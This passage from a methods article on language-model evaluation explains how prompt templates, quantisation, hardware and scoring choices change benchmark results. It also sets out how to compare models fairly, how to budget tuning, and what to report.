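| Zhuang and colleagues | Crossed, 2 levels | May have changed with precision for two models | 3 levels in a parallel test | None crossed |
| Ozaki | 3 levels in one family | One workstation type | 2 levels on 14 models, a third on 7 | Engine version uncontrolled |
| Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati | Crossed, 3 levels | Fixed | Fixed | Number and type of values varied |
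| Prasad and Pal | Crossed, 3 levels | Not a factor | Not a factor | Temperature crossed; quantisation method changed with precision |
| *Evaluation is All You Need* | Not a factor | Number of GPUs changed alone | Instruction position changed alone | Dataset version and option order changed alone |
| Yuan and colleagues | Crossed, 3 levels | GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size crossed | Fixed | None crossed |

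Other studies vary the prompt and several other settings but leave out precision and hardware. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) analyses the number of examples, the prompt's wording, the template and the temperature. *Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures* (2025) includes ten prompts, the model and the inference engine in one regression. The regression has no interaction terms, so it can't show whether a prompt favours a particular model.

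A grid with many factors also produces many chance findings. *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology* (2026) therefore tests for effects in three phases. The first examines four factors and their two-way interactions on a small part of five benchmarks, without correcting for the number of comparisons. An effect counts only if it reappears at full scale and then with new models and data. This takes more work than a statistical correction, but it also tests whether the effect extends beyond the original models.

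### Comparing the sizes of the effects

Three of the studies varied both the prompt and the precision, and all found larger changes from the prompt. The best evidence comes from Li and colleagues, whose precision test measured both effects on the same models and questions. On the four benchmarks that allow both scoring methods, they scored each 4-bit model under four combinations of template and scoring method. The median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 21.7 points, while the median change from precision was 1.7 points.

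These two figures are not quite comparable, because the gap between the best and worst of four scores is naturally larger than the difference between two. For random, normally distributed scores, it would be about 1.8 times as large, which is far too little to explain a ratio of almost 13. But the 21.7 points also include the large effect of the scoring method, so the effect of the template alone is probably much smaller.

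In Ozaki's study, changing the prompt moved scores by up to 11 violations and changing the precision moved them by up to seven, but the precision result comes from only one model family. The pilot study by Zhuang and colleagues also found larger effects from the template, but it used only 50 questions per template.

The size of an effect also depends on which levels of each factor the researchers chose. Moving an instruction from one side of the question to the other changed scores by less than 2 points, while quantising one 7-billion-weight model to 2 bits instead of 8 cut the number of Polish-language tasks it solved from 30 to 10. The evidence that prompts matter more than precision therefore applies to fairly different templates and to quantisation down to 4 bits. Most of that evidence also comes from models with fewer than 10 billion weights, which usually lose more from quantisation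 than larger ones.

No study in the table crossed hardware with the template. The two may interact, because a template that asks for step-by-step reasoning produces longer answers, which are more likely to differ between GPUs. These differences would partly cancel in the average score, so the interaction might appear mainly as extra noise with the step-by-step template. Two models, two precisions, two GPU types and two templates would make 16 configurations, which is enough for a first test.

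## Which conditions should be equal when models are compared?

Which conditions should be equal depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Someone replacing the model in an existing system should test every candidate in that system's configuration. Someone who wants to know each model's best performance should let the settings differ but spend the same effort tuning each model. In both cases, the questions and the marking should be the same for every model.

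### Questions and marking

Even well-known scores on the same benchmark don't always come from the same questions. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure issues. A model that solves 334 of 477 problems scores 70.0%. On all 500, it could score from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how it did on the other 23.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), guidance from government institutes in nine countries and the EU, advises using the same scoring criteria and graders for every model. Under this guidance, how strictly to standardise prompts and settings depends on the goal. A shared marking rule can still be unfair to one model, as in Verma's MMLU test. The guidance recommends comparing automated marks with human judgements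 on a representative sample. When models are being compared, that sample should include answers from every model.

Some benchmarks also use a second language model, such as the one that simulates the customer in tau-bench. Epoch AI warns that the choice of this second model can noticeably change the score, so it should be the same for every model being compared.

### Four comparisons

The invented scores from the factorial example show how much the type of comparison can matter. With templates T1 and T2 respectively, model A scored 70 and 74 at 16 bits, and 68 and 72 at 4 bits. Model B scored 72 and 70 at 16 bits, and 66 and 64 at 4 bits. Suppose A's developer recommends 4 bits with T2, and B's developer recommends 16 bits with T1.

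| Comparison | Question it answers | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical conditions (16-bit, T1) | Which model is better in this setup? | 70 | 72 | −2 |
| Each developer's recommended conditions | Which is better if users follow the instructions? | 72 | 72 | 0 |
| Best configuration found for each model | Which scores higher after tuning? | 74 | 72 | +2 |
| Average over all four configurations | Which is better if the user's setup is unknown? | 71 | 68 | +3 |

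Which of two models ranks higher can depend on whether their best or average scores are compared. In Li and colleagues' tests on ToxiGen, across 48 configurations, Mistral had the higher best score (88.1% against Qwen's 87.5%), but Qwen had the higher average (81.1% against 79.8%). Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

**Identical conditions** suit someone who wants to replace one model with another without changing anything else. Effects that are the same size for both models cancel, and nobody has to decide how much to tune each model. For agentic benchmarks, Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold usually good enough for comparing models, and warns that customising it for each model risks tuning to the benchmark. However, a prompt may suit one model better than another, and the International Network points out that a model's poor result with one prompt is weak evidence of what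 it could do with a better one. The comparison is therefore a poor measure of ability, but it is still the right comparison for someone who can't change the prompt. Anyone who can change it should test a second template.

**Each developer's recommended conditions** are usually closer to how the developer expects people to run the model. They also avoid mismatches such as converting gpt-oss out of the 4-bit format OpenAI trained it in. Interfaces can cause mismatches too. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface lacks some features of Anthropic's own interface. But a developer may recommend settings that do well on popular benchmarks or make the model expensive to run. Evaluators can limit this by accepting only settings meant for general use and by reporting the cost of each answer. Any remaining advantage is real, because users can follow the same recommendations.

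Comparing models using **the best configuration found for each model** matters most when underestimating a model would be dangerous, for example when testing whether it could help with a cyberattack. For assessing frontier capabilities, Epoch AI recommends leading products such as Claude Code over a standard scaffold. However, the result depends on how hard someone searched for the best configuration, and developers have an incentive to search harder for their own model. An evaluator can largely correct for this by giving each model the same search budget and computing the final score on questions that weren't used in the search.

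**An average over plausible conditions** doesn't depend on one lucky or unlucky choice, but it may describe a setup that nobody uses. It also depends on which configurations the evaluator includes. Li and colleagues reduced their freedom to choose favourable settings by fixing the list before seeing the results, though they acknowledge that they picked it by hand. Publishing the score for every configuration lets readers weight them differently.

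### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose two models are equally good, and each one's score varies between configurations with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the best of k scores is expected to exceed the average by

2 × e(k)

where e(k) is the expected maximum of k draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

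| Configurations tried | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain over the average (points) | 0 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.7 |

A team that tries ten configurations for its own model and three for a rival's therefore gives its own model an expected lead of 1.4 points, even if the two models are equally good. Ozaki's ranking of models for editorial work had this weakness.

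Part of the gain may be luck that would disappear with new questions. Suppose half of the variance between configurations comes from lasting differences and half from the particular questions in the benchmark. On new questions, the best of ten configurations would then keep about 1.5 points of its 3.1-point gain, and the best of three would keep about 0.8 of its 1.7. The model with ten tries would still lead by 0.7 points. Using separate questions for selection and scoring removes the luck, but removing the remaining lead requires giving each model the same number of configurations to try.

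An equal budget means trying the same number of configurations for each model on the same tuning questions. The count should include every attempt someone looked at before choosing, even failed ones. Models can still benefit by different amounts. With ten tries, a model whose scores have a standard deviation of 4 points across configurations gains about 6.2 points on average, while one with a standard deviation of 1 point gains about 1.5. If the differences between configurations persist, the first model's best configuration is better, but people who don't tune their prompts won't get that benefit.

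The International Network calls tuning on the questions used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of testing. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score. This split is better suited to finding one model's best performance than to comparing two models. On GPQA-Diamond, it would leave only 40 to 59 questions for the final score. If two models disagree on 25% of the questions, a 50-question test can reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more.

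According to the guidance, the percentages are a rule of thumb, and the number of tuning questions usually matters more than their share. A few hundred tuning questions may be enough for a large benchmark. If the benchmark is small, an evaluator can split the questions in half, choose a configuration on each half, score it on the other half and average the two results. Every question then counts towards the final score, and no configuration is scored on the questions used to choose it.

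### Equal bits or equal memory

Models of different sizes need different amounts of memory at the same precision. A model with 70 billion weights, for example, needs four times as much memory for them as a model with 17.5 billion. If memory is held equal instead, 35 gigabytes can store 70 billion weights at 4 bits each, 35 billion at 8 bits or 17.5 billion at 16 bits.

| What is equal | Question it answers |
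|---|---|
| Bits per weight | Which model is better in this number format? |
| Memory | Which is the best model that fits on this machine? |
| Time or cost per answer | Which model gives the best answers for this budget? |
| Nothing, because each model runs in its released format | Which release is better as published? |

Comparing models at equal memory often favours a large quantised model. In the studies by Lee and colleagues and by Kurtić and colleagues, 4-bit GPTQ and AWQ lowered Llama-3.1-70B's average score by at most 0.4 points. A smaller 16-bit model would have to come within about half a point of the larger model's 16-bit score to beat the quantised version on similar benchmarks.

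The 35 gigabytes don't include all the memory the model needs. Scales for groups of weights would bring the 4-bit model to between 36 and 39 gigabytes in common formats, and the cache for earlier tokens needs additional memory. Models with very different numbers of weights can also have similar file sizes because they are released in different formats. The gpt-oss-120b file is about 65 gigabytes, roughly the size of a 16-bit model with 33 billion weights.

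Two models that take up the same memory can run at different speeds. If both use all their weights for every token, a 70-billion-weight model does about four times as much arithmetic as a 17.5-billion-weight one. With one prompt at a time, reading the weights from memory usually takes most of the time, so the two may be about equally fast. With many prompts at once, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and the 70-billion-weight model is slower.

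A model that reasons at length may cost several times as much per answer as another model with the same length limit. The International Network advises reporting reasoning effort alongside the score, since higher effort generally improves results and costs more. To find which model is better value, an evaluator has to compare scores at a similar cost per answer.

### MLPerf compares the hardware instead

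MLPerf Inference, a set of industry benchmarks from the MLCommons consortium, compares computer systems. In its closed division, all entrants in a given test run the same reference model. They may quantise the model but not retrain it, and its score must stay above a target, typically 99% of the reference score but 99.9% for some tests. The benchmarks measure speed, and some tests also limit response time.

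Entrants can use different precisions because the quality target limits how much accuracy they can trade for speed. If the reference model scores 80%, a target of 99% of that score allows a loss of 0.8 points. That loss is acceptable in a test of hardware, but it could reverse the order of two closely matched language models. An evaluator choosing a model can still set a minimum score and pick the cheapest configuration that reaches it.

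### Conditions nobody outside can control

An evaluator who tests a closed model through a commercial service can't set its precision, GPU or batch size, but can record what is visible. *The Silent Hyperparameter* recommends noting the provider, the exact model name, the date and every setting in the request. Some services also return a system fingerprint, a code meant to change when the system behind the service changes. With a routing service, the evaluator should record which provider answered each request and whether the service retried it or switched providers.

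Pape and colleagues also advise repeating important tests and treating the results as specific to the time of testing. If both models run behind services, alternating requests between them keeps one from running mostly at busy times. Repeating a test shows how much a score drifts, but it can't reveal a constant difference, such as one service always using an 8-bit cache.

For an open model, the evaluator can run the same questions locally in Hugging Face's transformers library as a reference implementation and compare the scores. For a closed model, the closest equivalent is the developer's own service. Epoch AI points out that such services often give weaker data security guarantees than third-party ones, so evaluators may not want to send them private benchmark questions.

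Evaluators can also check their set-up by trying to reproduce a published score. The International Network suggests doing this with the two to five exploratory questions, but so few would reveal only a severe fault. If the published score is 75%, reliably detecting a shortfall of 5 points takes about 590 questions. Every model should get the same check, because an evaluator who looks for faults only when a preferred model does badly will correct more errors in that model's favour.

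The evaluator should limit the claim to what the test covered. The test may show that model A did better than model B through two named services in the first half of December. It can't show that A's weights are better, because the services may have run the models at different precisions or with different software.

### A protocol for a small team

Suppose a small team is choosing between two open models, each with about 8 billion weights, and plans to run the one it picks on its own GPU, quantised to 4 bits.

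1. **Write down the question.** The team wants to know which model answers more questions correctly in 4 bits on its machine, with the kind of prompts its users write. It therefore needs identical conditions, averaged over a few templates.
2. **Fix the plan before seeing any results.** The team writes three templates and chooses one engine version, decoding rule, length limit and marking rule. Each model uses its own chat template. The team also decides which difference it will test. The International Network recommends going further and having someone review the planned experiments and a draft of the report before testing begins.
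3. **Separate the questions.** The team keeps 1,000 questions for the final scores and uses others to adjust prompts or find bugs.
4. **Start small.** It runs five of the other questions in every configuration, saves the exact tokens that reach each model and reads the answers. This can reveal duplicated tokens, cut-off answers and correct answers that the marking rule misses.
5. **Run the main grid.** Two models, two precisions (4 and 16 bits) and three templates make 12 configurations. The team runs them in random order on the same 1,000 questions.
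6. **Check the hardware.** It repeats one template on a second type of GPU with both models and both precisions. That adds four configurations, for a total of 16 configurations and 16,000 answers.
7. **Check the marking.** Someone marks 50 answers from each model by hand without knowing which model wrote them.
8. **Analyse the planned difference first.** The team calculates the average lead in 4 bits from the paired results. It then looks at how the lead changes with the template, precision and GPU, and labels any unplanned finding as exploratory.
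9. **Report every configuration.** The report includes the ones that failed and the ones that favour the losing model.

If the two models disagree on a quarter of the questions, 1,000 questions are enough to reliably detect a 4.4-point difference within one configuration. If the difference is smaller, the team can use more questions or choose between the models on speed or cost.

With a budget of only 4,000 answers, the team should run both models in 4 bits with two templates on all 1,000 questions. Spreading the same budget over all 16 configurations would leave 250 questions in each and raise the smallest reliably detectable difference in a configuration to 8.9 points. The team can drop the hardware check first, because rounding differences between GPUs behave mostly like random noise, and then the 16-bit runs, because it doesn't plan to use that precision. A second template is worth keeping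 because prompts have changed rankings more often than precision has. A fractional design would also save runs, but in a grid this small it could mix the difference between the models with interactions. If 4,000 answers are too many, the team can use one template and limit its claim to that template.

### What to report

Li and colleagues propose a one-page GRID card for each model and benchmark. It gives the score and the settings used to produce it, including the template, decoding, number of examples, scoring rule, quantisation and a code identifying the exact weights. It also reports the lowest, average and highest scores over a named set of configurations, and lists what the evaluator did not vary. On TruthfulQA, for example, a card reporting Qwen's best score of 69.3% would also have to report its lowest score of 14.0% and its average of 54.0%.

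The card also records how often a change of configuration would reverse a pass or fail. Let p be the share of n configurations in which a model passes. The share of configuration pairs that disagree is then

2n/(n − 1) × p(1 − p)

With a pass mark of 70%, two evaluators who picked different configurations at random would have disagreed 49.6% of the time on whether Qwen passed BBQ.

Li and colleagues admit that someone can game the card by choosing a favourable set of configurations. They say that if the card is used in regulation, an authority other than the person making the claim should govern it. The list of settings also leaves out the inference engine and the GPU.

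Pape and colleagues ask for more detail from evaluators who control more of the system. Someone who runs a model on their own machine should report the engine and its version, the exact model file, the precision, the hardware, the decoding settings and how the software handled the prompt. They also recommend publishing the score for every question so that readers can run paired tests. They don't mention the scoring rule, which can also have a large effect on scores.

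Official guidance is still developing. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft of NIST AI 800-2, voluntary guidance on choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST invited comments until the end of March. Its list of updates in early December 2026 did not include a final version. The International Network's July document builds on the draft and recommends that evaluators keep full logs and record which settings they tried and discarded, and why.

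| | GRID card | Pape and colleagues | International Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and decoding settings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scoring rule | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| Engine and hardware | Not listed | Yes | Provider and known serving details |
| Scores in other configurations | Lowest, average and highest | A second engine, for leaderboards | Effects of changes made during tuning |
| Result for each question | Not on the card | Published where possible | Kept in the logs |
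| Discarded settings | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |

Discarded settings are the easiest to leave out, and without them a reader can't tell whether a score is the best of three or thirty. A small team can cover everything in the table with a settings file for each run, a spreadsheet with one row per question and one column per configuration, and a dated list of everything it tried.
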